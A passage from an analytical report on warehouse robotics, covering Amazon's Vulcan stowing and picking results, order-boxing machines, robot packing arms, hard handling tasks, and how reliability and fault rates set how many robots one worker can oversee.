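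The robots' average of 224 units per hour was also a quarter below their target of 300. A newer version of the matching software estimates the chance of success for each combination of item, bin and movement, and it raised the rate by about 7% in a separate test. The same gain would bring the robots to about 240, almost the human average. In that test, one cell averaged 308 units per hour even with the older software, so the robots can reach the target for a while, but this doesn't show that they could sustain it for a month.

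### How much labour the stowing robots could save

Hudson and colleagues provide enough figures for a rough estimate of the labour saved. Suppose robots stow a share q of the items at r units per hour each, one worker feeds n robots, and people stow h units per hour by hand. Compared with a site without robots, the hours of human work are

$$\frac{H}{H_0} = q\,\frac{h}{n\,r} + (1-q)$$

With q = 0.8, h = 243, n = 3 and r = 224, this comes to 0.29 + 0.20 = 0.49. Stowing 10,000 items would take 20 hours of human work instead of 41, or about half. The calculation assumes that:

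- robots really do take 80% of items, which is the design target and not a measured result
- one worker can check and feed 672 items an hour, or one every 5.4 seconds, and set aside unsuitable ones without losing time
- people stow the remaining 20% at their usual average speed
- nobody spends any time on dropped items, jams, repairs or maintenance.

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

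| Assumption | Hours of work per 10,000 items | Compared with no robots |
|---|---|---|
| No robots | 41.2 | 100% |
| All the assumptions above | 20.1 | 49% |
| The remaining items take people 50% longer than average | 24.2 | 59% |
| Robots take only 60% of items | 25.4 | 62% |
| One worker can feed only two robots | 26.1 | 63% |
| Each defect takes a person one minute | 27.6 | 67% |

The last row uses the measured defect rate, about 450 defects for every 8,000 items the robots stow. If each defect took 2.8 minutes to fix, the robots would save no labour, even before counting maintenance. One minute per defect may be too much for a toy lying beside the cell and far too little for a leaking bottle under a robot. The time already spent fixing people's own mistakes should also be subtracted from the total. A site considering such a system should therefore first measure how long its interventions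 take.

Faster robots would help only if the worker who feeds them could keep up. At the target of 300 units per hour each, three robots would need an item every four seconds. Automating the feeding would save more, but Hudson and colleagues chose a person for this step because people can spot an expired date or an opened box and solve problems.

Amazon currently uses the robots less widely than the calculation assumes, mainly for the top rows and the rows just above the floor. Hudson and colleagues estimate that people would stow 4.5% faster overall if robots filled only the top rows. The gain in output is small, but workers would also no longer have to climb step ladders.

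### Why picking is different

When the robot stows, it can choose from as many as 1,664 combinations of 32 items and up to 52 bins, and the software can leave the awkward ones for later. To fill a customer's order, however, the robot has to get one particular item out of one particular bin, even if that item is lying under three others.

The robot first has to find the item. It can't scan a barcode inside a crowded bin, so it compares its camera image with earlier pictures of the product. This works poorly for products in nearly identical packages, such as black and white versions of the same earphones.

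The robot then has to get the item out without bringing others along. When it lifts a product out of an open tote, gravity tends to keep the neighbouring items in place. On a shelf the item comes out sideways, so friction can drag the next one with it, and anything that passes the edge falls. The item also has to clear a raised lip at the front of the bin and sometimes a metal bar at the side.

Before a shelf reaches Amazon's picking robot, software checks whether the robot could identify the item, reach it, move it past the lip and bar, and hold it by suction. The software uses pictures of the bins that imaging stations around the warehouse already take. If the robot couldn't do all of this, the order goes to a person. At the robot's station, one arm lifts the bands with a hook, and another grips the item with a suction cup and pulls it onto a small conveyor just below the bin.

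A camera on the picking arm tracks all the items in the bin ten times a second. If the suction cup slips off, the robot tries again at the item's new position. If a second item starts to come out, the robot stops and pushes both back. These corrections raised the success rate from 86% to 91%.

### Amazon's results on picking

Park and colleagues report what happened to every request sent to the robot in a working warehouse between January and March 2025:

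| Outcome | Requests | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Item picked successfully | 4,690 | 71.5% |
| Attempted, but failed | 467 | 7.1% |
| No safe way found to pick the item | 1,246 | 19.0% |
| Problem with the bands or the system | 158 | 2.4% |
| **Total** | **6,561** | **100%** |

The success rate of 91% counts only the 5,157 requests on which the robot attempted a pick. A warehouse manager would care more about the 71.5% of requests that the robot completed, because the rest still need attention, usually from a person at another station. These requests had already passed the check that screens out difficult items. Before Amazon introduced that check, the robot found no way to pick more than 60% of items. If the check lets through 80% of customers' requests, the most the system is designed for, robots would complete about 57% of all picks.

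Two-thirds of the failed attempts were missed picks, in which the item stayed in the bin. The suction cup often couldn't hold the item because only a narrow or uneven side, such as the spine of a book, faced the front. The engineers have tried a thin blade with suction on its surface, which could slide in beside the item and pull it by its larger side. In a quarter of the failures, the robot took more than one item. It picked the wrong item 16 times, or in about one in 320 attempts, and caused damage 7 times, or in about one in 740.

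There is much less evidence on speed. Amazon said at launch that the robot works about as fast as its employees, but Park and colleagues give no hourly rate. Their robot ran for about six hours each weekday for six months and processed 12,000 requests, or only about 15 an hour. The station was new, had frequent faults at first and probably spent much of the time waiting, so its real working speed must be higher. Still, the trial doesn't show that the robot could work as fast as a person over a whole shift.

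Amazon's Sequoia system, introduced at a Houston warehouse in 2023, stores items in containers instead of fabric shelves and brings them to workers at a comfortable height. The workers still take out the items that customers have ordered. A robotic arm called Sparrow then combines the leftover items so that only full containers go back, 虎嗅网 reports.

### Other evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (Wang, Vanbaar and colleagues, 2025), presented at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems, describes an Amazon robot that picks items from totes. Its gripper has several suction cups, and a model predicts which way of using them is most likely to succeed. In a week of about 17,000 real picks, the results suggested 38% fewer mispicks and 41% fewer dropped items than with the previous method, but only 2% fewer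 cases of taking several items at once. These figures are relative to the previous method, so they don't show how often the new robot fails. They do suggest that taking several items at once is hard to prevent, even when gravity helps the robot.

The last picking failures disappear slowly, as Amazon's older robot Robin shows. Robin takes parcels one at a time from a jumbled pile and can start with whichever looks easiest. In a production test published in 2023, with about 1.16 million picks for each method, learning from past picks raised its success rate from 92.3% to 93.7%, according to 虎嗅网. By then Robin had handled more than two billion parcels. A failure rate of about 6% is evidently acceptable when a failed pick leaves the parcel in the pile and the robot can try again.

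Figures from outside Amazon are lower. *Towards Reliable Sequential Object Picking in Clutter* (2026) describes a robot that came second in a 2025 contest on picking named objects from a cluttered bin in a given order. In ten laboratory rounds, the robot removed an average of 68% of the objects within the time limit. In the three contest rounds, it picked two, one and eleven objects, of which one, one and eight were in the right order. Program errors spoiled the first two rounds. Its builders want to improve the gripper and the recognition of objects, especially transparent ones.

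The 68% is more comparable to Amazon's 71.5% than to its 91%, because it counts objects the robot never managed to pick. But the two tasks differ too much to rank the robots. The contest robot had no software to keep difficult objects away from it, and Amazon's robot had been adjusted for months in one building.

*ORB* (2025), about a robot that fetches and restocks supplies for operating rooms, uses a stricter test. A run counts as a success only if the robot restocks four items and fetches one without help. A robot that succeeded 91% of the time on each of these five tasks would pass only 62% of the time (0.91⁵). For a site that wants to leave a robot alone for a few hours, this kind of test is more useful than the success rate of a single pick.

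### How far Vulcan has spread

In May 2025, Amazon presented its stowing and picking robots together under the name Vulcan. It said they could handle about 75% of the types of items it stores and were in use at two warehouses, in Spokane, Washington, and Hamburg, Germany. Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon had 175 fulfilment centres, so Vulcan started in about 1% of them. Amazon planned to install more of the robots in Europe and the United States over the next couple of years.

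The systems are fairly large. According to *Amazon's Vulcan Robot is Set to Revolutionize Order Fulfillment*, one has ten robot arms and takes up 350 square feet (33 square metres). The picking station, however, has the same footprint as a manual one, which makes it easier to fit into an existing building.

Vulcan was still not widely used in October 2026, but Dresser, Amazon's robotics chief, expected it to be in 2027. He counted a few thousand robot arms across the company, including Robin and Sparrow as well as Vulcan. In mid-2026, Amazon said it would more than double its total number of arms that year.

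Amazon's plans for robot arms don't always work out. In October 2025, it announced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several arms, in *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025). According to a note added to the article four months later, Amazon no longer uses Blue Jay in its operations, although other projects still use the underlying technology.

Vulcan has lasted longer than that and has far better published results, but Amazon would need vastly more of these robots to change how it stores its goods. By the time of the 2025 paper, the stowing robots had handled 500,000 items, as many as Amazon's workers stow in about 19 minutes. If each robot stowed 224 units per hour for 20 hours a day all year, Amazon would need roughly 6,800 of them to take over 80% of the stowing, and more robots for picking.

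## Packing and boxing orders

Once goods are out of storage, they still have to be packed. Machines already do much of this work, mostly by building the box around the goods. This avoids the hardest step, which is reaching into a box to put them down.

| Step | Machines that do it now | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing the order together | Conveyors, some robot arms | Put most items into totes |
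| Checking | Scanners, scales, size sensors | Judge the condition of the goods |
| Choosing a box or bag | Software | Deal with unusual goods |
| Forming it | Box and bag machines | Fold boxes at manual benches |
| Placing the items | A few robot arms | Nearly all of it |
| Adding protection | Machines that cut packaging to size | Pad fragile goods |
| Sealing and labelling | Tape, glue and heat sealers, label machines | Finish hand-packed orders |
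| Sorting parcels | Conveyors, arms such as Amazon's Robin | Move parcels to the dock, clear faults |

A single site can combine machine and manual packing. In 2026, Supply Chain Dive toured an Amazon warehouse in Kent, Washington, where about 3,500 people work. Automated paths there send single-item and multi-item orders to different areas. A machine measures each single item and wraps it in the right amount of material. People pack the multi-item orders, using software that suggests the box and a dispenser that cuts the tape. Amazon says that at some sites, its robot arm Sparrow puts items into totes for the people who pack these orders.

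Checking packed orders is only partly automated. A scale can reveal a missing item if the software has every product's weight on file, but it can't detect an item in the wrong colour or a cracked bottle that hasn't leaked.

### Machines that build the package around the goods

CartonWrap, from the Italian company CMC, makes boxes from a continuous strip of folded cardboard. A worker puts an order on the intake belt, sensors measure it, and the machine forms a fitted box around it. Nobody has to choose a box, and there is little empty space to fill with padding.

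The limits in the table come from CMC's brochures for CartonWrap and Genesys, Printweek's *CMC Packaging Automation launches new right-size boxmaker* and Packsize's *The CVP Series*.

| Machine | Maximum boxes per hour | Box size |
|---|---|---|
| CMC CartonWrap | 1,000 | 240 × 150 × 30 to 600 × 350 × 200 mm |
| CMC Genesys | 850 | 270 × 210 × 60 to 560 × 380 × 290 mm |
| CMC Genesys Compact | 500 | 270 × 210 × 48 to 560 × 380 × 290 mm |
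| Packsize CVP Impack | 500 | More than 100 mm high |
| Packsize CVP Everest | 1,100 | More than 28 mm high |

Packsize advertises its machines for goods of any shape or texture. This is plausible for goods within the size limits, because the machine only has to measure and enclose them, not grip them. But a football is too tall for the standard CartonWrap, and a phone cable would ship in a box at least 24 cm long.

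Bags suit small goods better than boxes do. Amazon has converted plastic-bag machines to measure an order, cut a paper bag to fit and seal it with heat. Suppliers are still releasing new models, and MHW Magazine's *Pregis launches new packaging system to cut waste and fulfilment costs* describes one for made-to-measure mailers.

### Amazon's boxing machines since 2019

The Daily Star's *Amazon rolls out machines that pack orders and replace jobs*, a Reuters report from 2019, describes CartonWrap machines at a handful of Amazon warehouses. People who had worked on the project said the machines made 600 to 700 boxes an hour, four to five times as many as a person. The machines' rate is about two-thirds of CMC's maximum, and the comparison implies that a person packs about 145 boxes an hour by hand.

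But each machine needed one worker to load orders, another to supply cardboard and glue, and occasionally a technician to clear jams. Output per worker was therefore at most about 325 boxes an hour, or 2.2 times the manual rate.

Amazon was considering installing two $1 million machines at each of dozens more warehouses, and expected to remove at least 24 jobs per warehouse. That number is plausible. Two machines making 1,300 boxes an hour do the work of nine packers and need four operators, so they save five people at any one time. Running them all week takes about 4.2 crews, so they save about 21 jobs. These warehouses typically employed more than 2,000 people, so 24 jobs were about 1% of the staff.

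SCDigest thought at the time that CMC's limited production and the need for a technician on site might slow the rollout. It was slow in Europe. Amazon's box-making machines arrived there only under a plan, dated to 2025 by Packaging Europe, to install more than 70 box and bag machines that year and eventually hundreds. Amazon said 18 new machines would bring Britain's total from one to 19. An employee still places each item in the box-making machine.

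Machine bagging is much more common in North America. Amazon says its converted machines helped it avoid 288 million plastic bags in 2025. If each paper bag replaced one plastic bag, the machines made an average of nearly 800,000 paper bags a day.

Amazon has also eliminated the packing step for some orders. Since 2019, it has shipped more than a billion packages in the product's own packaging, which needs only a label. A labelling machine can apply the label even to an irregular shape.

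### Orders with several items

Several loose items are harder to box this way because the machine has to measure and enclose them as one bundle. To bring the items of an order together before boxing, CMC uses the Vary-Tote, a container with adjustable width and height that holds up to 10 kg. In an entry for the trade fair MODEX's *Innovation Awards* (2024), CMC says that adding a carousel for the totes eliminates "the need for human intervention". The claim presumably covers only the boxing line, since a person or a picking robot still has to fill the totes.

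When a packing machine runs at 650 boxes an hour, a worker loading it has 5.5 seconds per order. If the order has three items, placed one by one, the worker has 1.8 seconds for each. A site with many such orders needs more loaders, which reduces the machine's advantage in output per worker.

### Arms that put goods into ordinary packaging

The alternative is a robot arm that works at an existing packing bench. Physical Intelligence (2026) develops robot foundation models, large neural networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Its partner Ultra uses these models to control arms that pack customer orders in American warehouses. Remote staff step in when a robot gets stuck. In one full shift, the system ran at 96.4% autonomy.

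RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports a packing rate of 165 an hour. Amazon's hand packers filled a similar 145 boxes an hour in 2019, though the orders may have differed in difficulty. A boxing machine is several times faster, but it takes up much more room (44 square metres for the Genesys Compact) and needs enough orders to keep it busy, so a robot arm may suit a small site better.

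People disagree about how much human help is acceptable. In *Nomagic’s new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success* (Kahn, 2026), Markus Wulfmeier, chief scientist of the Polish company Nomagic, says robots often stop making economic sense if a person has to step in even once an hour. If Ultra's 96.4% is a share of time, people were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift, probably in many short calls, which is too much by Wulfmeier's standard. But a remote helper can look after several robots without walking to any of them, so each call costs less than help from someone on the warehouse floor.

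Nomagic's robots pick and pack orders for the Swiss online retailer Brack.Alltron. Nomagic says a new model, backed by older software that catches its errors, has roughly halved the number of interventions the robots need there. Brack.Alltron's founder says the robots now work autonomously through nights and Sundays, which is good evidence that they can run for hours with few staff.

### Why filling a box is harder than planning it

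*PackLab* (2026) describes box filling as a series of choices. At each step t, the robot has a map of how high the contents of the box reach at every point, and a set of items still waiting. It chooses

$$a_t = (b_t, o_t, x_t, y_t)$$

where b is the next item, o the way it faces, and x and y its position. Gravity settles the height. Five items that can each face two ways already allow 5! × 2⁵ = 3,840 combinations of order and direction, before the robot considers any positions.

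Computers can find a good arrangement quickly. *Gripper-Aware Automatic Dense Packing of Irregular Objects* (Qin, McCann and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that takes about three seconds per object. The robot's gripper also needs room in the box, so the program plans for the object and the gripper as a single body. After letting go, the robot pushes the object sideways to close the gap left for its fingers.

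They tested this on seven printed objects, including vases and ducks, and a container that barely held them all:

| Version | Share of the objects' volume that fitted | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 96% | 5 of 5 |
| Without the sideways push | 71% | 5 of 5 |
| Planning without the gripper | 26% | 0 of 5 |

When the plan did not account for the gripper, it put the first object tight into a corner, and the gripper's fingers hit the walls. With the objects in random order instead of largest first, only 75% to 81% of the volume fitted. The robot had a digital model of every object and a known way to grip it, which a warehouse may not have for a new product.

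Small errors add up over an order. Qin and colleagues cite an earlier robot that completed 83% of five-item orders when it didn't check the box after each placement. If the errors were independent, it placed each item correctly 96% of the time. Even with regular boxes, a real robot in *Online 3D Bin Packing with Fast Stability Validation and Stable Rearrangement Planning* (2025) filled 71.2% of the space, compared with 80.5% in simulation.

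### Kits, fragile goods and gifts

Even one step of packing a kit can be hard for a robot, although the contents are the same every time. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes one such step at a Siemens factory in Germany. A two-armed robot had to take a transparent bag containing a manual and a cable from a pile and tuck it into a box beside the product. People recorded 2,535 demonstrations by controlling the robot remotely. They had to leave out shaking the bag to settle its contents and curling it to fit, which workers do naturally.

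The results fell short of expectations. In 65% of the failed attempts, some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product, so the box couldn't close flat. In 23%, the robot grabbed several bags. The failure percentages for one trial with 30 bags are possible only if 13 or 26 attempts failed, so the robot packed at most 17 bags correctly.

More practice can make robots much better at packing. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots shared their attempts at packing phones. The training software gave extra weight to moments in successful runs that resembled the seconds before a failure. Success rose from 79.2% to 98.3% in 120 trials, split evenly between two robots that had supplied no training data. With only two failures among them, the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. Training also required people to judge every attempt and reset the bench.

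Amazon packs fragile goods in boxes instead of paper bags, and Packsize's CVP Impack can switch to double-wall cardboard for them. Two glasses can knock together inside even a strong box, so someone still has to wrap them separately.

Gift packing is partly automated. CMC can print inside the box, and Antalis lists an invoice printer and leaflet feeders as options for CartonWrap. Folding tissue paper around a scarf or tying a ribbon is closer to the Siemens bag task than to forming a box.

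### How failures show up

| Failure | Likely cause | Where someone notices it |
|---|---|---|
| Jam | Item sticks out or cardboard feeds crookedly | At the machine, immediately |
| Torn bag | Sharp corner or weak seal | During sorting or delivery |
| Crushed goods | Box too tight or too weak | Usually at the customer's home |
| Wrong or missing item | Mistake in picking or loading | On the scale if the weight is off, otherwise at the customer's home |

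A machine that rarely jams may still pack badly, and this shows up days later when customers return their orders. Amazon says 99.9% of packages arrive undamaged in its service for orders from other sales channels. At that rate, a machine packing 650 boxes an hour would produce a damaged parcel about every 90 minutes. An assessor should compare return rates for machine-packed and hand-packed orders of the same products.

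### Packing in factories

Packing machines in factories run much faster. Beckhoff (2026) describes one that fills up to 170 cartons a minute, more than nine times the rate of the fastest boxing machine above. Rockwell Automation's *Extraordinary functionality in half the space* describes one that handles 1,200 bottles a minute. Another manufacturer, Massman, builds a machine that forms, loads and seals cases. According to Rockwell Automation, Massman designs it for at least 98% equipment effectiveness, which combines running time, speed and the share of good output.

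These machines can be so fast because every bottle has the same shape and arrives the same way up. Food plants have the same advantage when the product is already in uniform jars or packets. A machine like this probably packed the shampoo into its case, but in the warehouse the same shampoo may be boxed with a cable in one order and a frying pan in the next.

### What is left at the packing bench

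Machines already do everything from choosing the package to labelling it for a single item of ordinary size, and a person only has to feed the machine. People still do most of the gathering of several items, cushioning of fragile ones, gift wrapping and judging of the condition of goods. Robot arms have begun to do some of the placing, but the 97% exposure score for packing work does not reliably indicate how much of it a given site could automate.

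How much time a boxing machine saves depends on the mix of orders. According to CMC's listing on DirectIndustry, 60% of e-commerce shipments are multi-line orders, which contain more than one product, though CMC sells machines for such orders and has an interest in a high figure. At 145 boxes an hour, 1,000 orders take 6.9 hours to pack by hand. If a boxing machine takes only the 400 single-product orders, at 325 per worker-hour, the total falls to 5.4 hours, a saving of 22%. If the machine could take all 1,000 at that rate and filling the totes added no work, the saving would be 55%.

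## Recognising the handling tasks that robots still do badly

The work left at the packing bench, such as wrapping two glasses or tucking a cable into a kit, shares many features with the items that Amazon's robots drop or refuse. An assessor can look for these warning signs before asking a supplier for any figures. If a task has one, that is a reason to test it more carefully. If it has several, people will probably keep doing it for now.

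| Warning sign | Everyday example | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Soft or changing shape | Putting a jumper into a plastic bag | Bags that arrive crumpled |
| Clear or shiny surface | Taking one blister pack from a pile | The site's own packaging under its own lights |
| Tight clutter | Pulling a book out of a full shelf | Full shelves, including items at the back |
| Insertion by feel | Pressing a charger into a snug cardboard insert | Inserts that are slightly bent |
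| Turning an item within the hand | Rolling a bottle until its barcode faces the scanner | Items that arrive in any position |
| Two-handed work | Holding a bag open while filling it | The whole movement, with no frame to hold the bag |
| Heavy but fragile load | Lifting a case of wine by its sides | Full cases at working speed |
| Unforeseen exceptions | Finding a leaking bottle in a tote | A week of ordinary stock that nobody has sorted first |

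### Soft, shiny and crowded goods

Six numbers describe where a rigid carton is and which way it faces, but a bag needs more because each part of it can move separately and its shape changes when the gripper touches it. At the Siemens factory, the robot packed at most 17 of 30 soft bags correctly.

Some soft goods are fairly easy for robots to handle. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that soft shipping packages and suction cups have developed together, so suction is now the quickest way to pick up these packages. His colleague Benjie Holson adds that a robot folding towels can be off by a centimetre or more without spoiling the result. Soft goods are hard to handle when they have to end up in an exact place or shape.

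Robots have trouble locating clear and shiny surfaces with their cameras. Many robots measure distance by projecting light onto an object or by matching the same spot in two images. Light passes through clear plastic, and a reflection on foil appears in a different place in each camera's image, so the robot may reach for a surface that isn't there. The Siemens bags were transparent as well as soft, so that result is some evidence that clear packaging is hard to handle, but it doesn't separate the effect of transparency from that of softness.

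In tight clutter, neighbouring items hide part of the item the robot is reaching for, leave no room for its gripper, and move when it pulls. Amazon's stowing robots succeeded in 91% of attempts when a bin had free space, but in only 67% when they first had to push things aside. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), a benchmark for the models that control robots, similarly finds that these models can often carry out a single motion in an easy scene but don't yet cope reliably with real handling difficulties such as clutter and partly hidden objects.

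### Work that depends on touch and force

When a plug is a millimetre off, a person feels it catch on the rim and shifts it. A camera often can't see the point of contact because the plug or the gripper covers it. Rivière and Denain describe a robot that inserted four types of rigid connector without failing, but took 27 seconds for each. A ByteDance robot threads shoelaces through eyelets with 83% success, but takes about five times as long as a person. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability at human speed for connectors on flexible cables, which are harder to insert. However, its robots repeat one kind of insertion in battery packs, while a packing bench may have a different insert for every product.

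People turn an object within the hand by holding it with some fingers and moving it with others. A gripper with two stiff jaws can hardly do this, and *The Developments and Challenges towards Dexterous and Embodied Robotic Manipulation* (2025) reports that research on robot handling still focuses mainly on two-fingered grippers. A warehouse can avoid the problem by adding a machine that turns the item, as Amazon does in its stowing cells. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes a robot that turned a key with its grippers, without putting it down, and opened a lock. This was one of several household challenges that Holson had set for robots, along with turning a sock inside out and washing a greasy pan. On average, the robots succeeded 52% of the time.

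Two-handed work is difficult because each arm moves the object that the other is holding. In *ManiLadder*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 112 simulated tasks at four levels of difficulty and adjusted them until the tasks within each level were roughly equally hard for a small control model. They then trained a larger model separately on the one-armed and two-armed tasks of the second level. It succeeded in 24% of attempts with one arm and 12% with two. Sharing a load with a person is a further step. One of the newer challenges in Holson's *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* is to carry a coffee table through a door with someone at the other end.

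With a heavy but fragile load, the robot may have no safe way to grip. If a gripper holds a case of mass m from two sides and lifts it with acceleration a, each side has to press with at least

$$F_{\min} = \frac{m\,(g+a)}{2\mu}$$

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures the friction between gripper and case. For a 15 kg case of wine and μ = 0.4, that is about 184 newtons per side just to hold the case still, as if someone had placed a 19 kg weight on each side. A heavier case needs more force, while a more fragile one tolerates less, so at some point there is no force that neither drops nor crushes it. Lifting from below avoids the squeeze but requires room underneath.

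Rivière and Denain class handling items of varying weight and fragility as ready for production. Their evidence is Vulcan holding a bag of sweets and Stretch lifting heavy cartons, but neither load is both heavy and fragile. Amazon's stowing robots damaged something in only 0.2% of attempts, though the boxes they crushed were light.

Unforeseen exceptions are hard for robots because engineers can't list them all and a model learns little about events that are rare in its training data. They still occur in tasks that robots have done for years. Goldberg (2025) writes in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* that the parcel-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, still drop a package a few times an hour and that people then help out.

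### What one fault in a hundred means

A success rate of 99% sounds excellent, but a robot that handles 224 items an hour, as Amazon's stowing robots do, would then have about two faults an hour. At 99.9%, it would have one about every four and a half hours. If a robot handles r items an hour with success rate p, and a person needs t hours to deal with each fault, that person can look after

$$n = \frac{u}{r\,(1-p)\,t}$$

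robots, where u is the share of working time spent on faults. The table uses u = 0.7, because two robots will sometimes stop at once and the person needs some slack.

| Success rate | Faults per robot per hour | Robots per person, 20 seconds per fault | 2 minutes per fault | 10 minutes per fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 11.2 | 11 | 1 | None |
| 99% | 2.2 | 56 | 9 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 0.22 | 562 | 93 | 18 |

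A remote helper who only has to point out the right item on a screen might fix a fault in twenty seconds. A fault that requires someone to walk to the robot might take two minutes, and a leaking bottle might take ten. Fixing faults faster therefore helps just as much as making them rarer.

Based on interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain estimate that warehouse robots such as Vulcan and Stretch are "over 99%, possibly 99.9%" reliable. One person can oversee ten times as many robots at 99.9% as at 99%. Amazon's stowing robots caused a defect in 4.8% of attempts, so even 99% overstates their reliability, and they belong near the top row of the table.

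The range is more plausible for parcels. Goldberg reports that Ambi's machines gathered 22 years of data while sorting more than 100 million packages, or about 520 an hour. If "a few" drops an hour means three, the success rate is about 99.4%.

A short demonstration can't establish success rates this high. A robot that handles 224 items in an hour without a failure could still have a true success rate below 99%. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a thousand would take 3,000 items in a row without a failure, or 13 hours at that pace.

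### Moravec's paradox

People easily miss these warning signs because the tasks seem simple. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but very hard or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. Moravec's paradox, as this is now called, is that tasks people find easy can be hard for machines, and vice versa. In packing, for example, a program can plan how to fill a box tightly in a few seconds per object, but robots struggle to tuck a bag into a box.

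Moravec's explanation was that evolution has been improving sight and movement for far longer than abstract thought. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) suggests that we misjudge these skills because we tend to rate a task's difficulty by how far the best people outdo everyone else. Nearly everyone is good at seeing and moving, so opening a plastic bag seems trivial.

The essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has tested the paradox. AI researchers pay attention to tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the other way round, and forget the many tasks that are easy or hard for both. For example, pushing a cart across a flat warehouse floor is easy for both, and predicting next year's bestselling toy is hard for both.

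We also can't use the paradox to predict how long a hard task will stay hard. Recognising objects in pictures was a standard example of a hard task until software suddenly got much better at it around 2012. Holson expected his hardest challenges to take a year or more, but a Physical Intelligence robot completed 11 of the 15 within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

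Specialists misjudge difficulty too. Gao and colleagues had to revise each simulated task about four times, on average, before it was as hard as they intended. The paradox is a good reason not to assume that a task is easy for a robot because it is easy for a person, but an assessor needs test results to judge anything more specific.

### Better hands or more data

A robot may fail because its hardware can't do the task or because its software hasn't learned how. Researchers disagree about which holds robots back more.

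Brooks thinks the main problem is touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In an experiment he describes, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she took about four times as long, although she could still see the match and feel the rest of her hand. Brooks also argues that nobody has built jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industry. Durability matters because a gripper handling 224 items an hour for 20 hours a day has to withstand 1.6 million grips a year.

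Goldberg thinks the main problem is a lack of training data. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest set of robot data he knew of in 2025 contained about one year of recordings. If robots need as much data as language models do, 10,000 robots recording around the clock would take ten years to collect it. Simulation is a poor substitute because an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. Goldberg would start with narrow jobs such as parcel sorting, use conventional engineering to make the robots reliable, and collect data while they work.

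The results on Holson's challenges are better evidence for the data side. Physical Intelligence's robots have no force sensors and judge forces from camera images, such as from how far a knife sinks into the bread. A comparison model without the company's earlier training on robot data completed none of the tasks. Holson had expected some of the tasks to require a sense of touch, and told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. But a success rate of 52% is far too low for warehouse work. Holson warns that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail, and that each step towards coping with such changes seems to take about ten times as much data.

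*ManiLadder* has evidence for both sides. Training a model on ten times as many demonstrations raised its success on one group of tasks only from 21% to 32%. The model received only images and instructions, so it may have needed touch or a better way of learning. On another task, stacking six blocks, two trained models succeeded at most 8% of the time, while control programs written by the language model GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time. Astra also had 20 practice runs and readings of the arm's position, but the simulated arm and gripper were the same, so the gripper was not the limit on that task.

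Those who focus on software also disagree among themselves. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) is a debate on whether large sets of demonstrations will be enough. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued that robots need experience because physical models break down outside controlled settings. Leslie Kaelbling replied that without such models "we risk systems that work, until they suddenly don't". Tedrake strongly supports the use of data, but he also wants robots to have force and touch sensors, not just cameras.

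Several of these sources have a commercial interest in the answer. Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment, Goldberg co-founded Ambi, and Physical Intelligence develops the models it tested.

An assessor can test whether a supplier's robot is physically capable of a particular task by asking an experienced operator to do it by remote control. If the operator succeeds, better software could probably succeed too. If the operator keeps failing, more demonstrations with that robot won't help much, because there are no good attempts to record. Physical Intelligence's gripper, for example, was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, which more data could not fix. The test isn't perfect, because the remote controls give no sense of touch, which may also cause the operator to fail.

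### What nursing and repair have in common with these tasks

Nursing and repair score low on Anthropic's index, and 최 gives contact with patients and delicate handwork as reasons. Both kinds of work combine several of the warning signs. A patient who needs help getting out of bed is heavy, fragile and soft, must be held with two arms, and may move unexpectedly.

The closest evidence on repair in Rivière and Denain's review is about connecting the cables inside a desktop computer. Robots had plugged cables into easily reached ports, but none had attempted to connect all the cables inside the case, where space is tight, much is hidden and the cables bend. Furniture assembly was even further off. In the best demonstration, the robot positioned one type of plank and a person drove all the screws. Erdil expects the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later than that of software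 engineers or researchers because it requires so much dexterity, though he calls his forecast speculative.

Exposure indices disagree about such jobs. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, which is partly based on Moravec's paradox, puts maintenance and construction among the groups least exposed to AI. The ability-based robot index ranks construction and extraction highest, but it reflects the goals of robotics rather than what robots can do now.

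Robots would also need to fail far less often in nursing. A robot that helped patients out of bed 20 times a day with a 99.9% success rate would fail about once every 50 days, and someone could be badly hurt. In a warehouse, one person could look after dozens of robots with the same success rate.

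## Testing general-purpose robots on handling work

Most warehouse robots do only one job. Stretch can't pack a kit, and Amazon built different robots for stowing and picking, even though both work on the same shelves. Several companies now want to teach robots many tasks with the same software, and some also want to give the robot a roughly human body. The software doesn't require such a body, since it can also control a pair of arms bolted to a table.

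### How a robot learns a task from demonstrations

When engineers build a machine for one task, they decide in advance how it will work. For Amazon's stowing robot, they designed a hook for the elastic bands, a plank for pushing items aside and software for matching items to bins. They can trace each kind of failure to a part and fix that part, but little of this design work would help the robot fold a carton.

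A robot foundation model learns movements from examples instead. Training usually has three stages:

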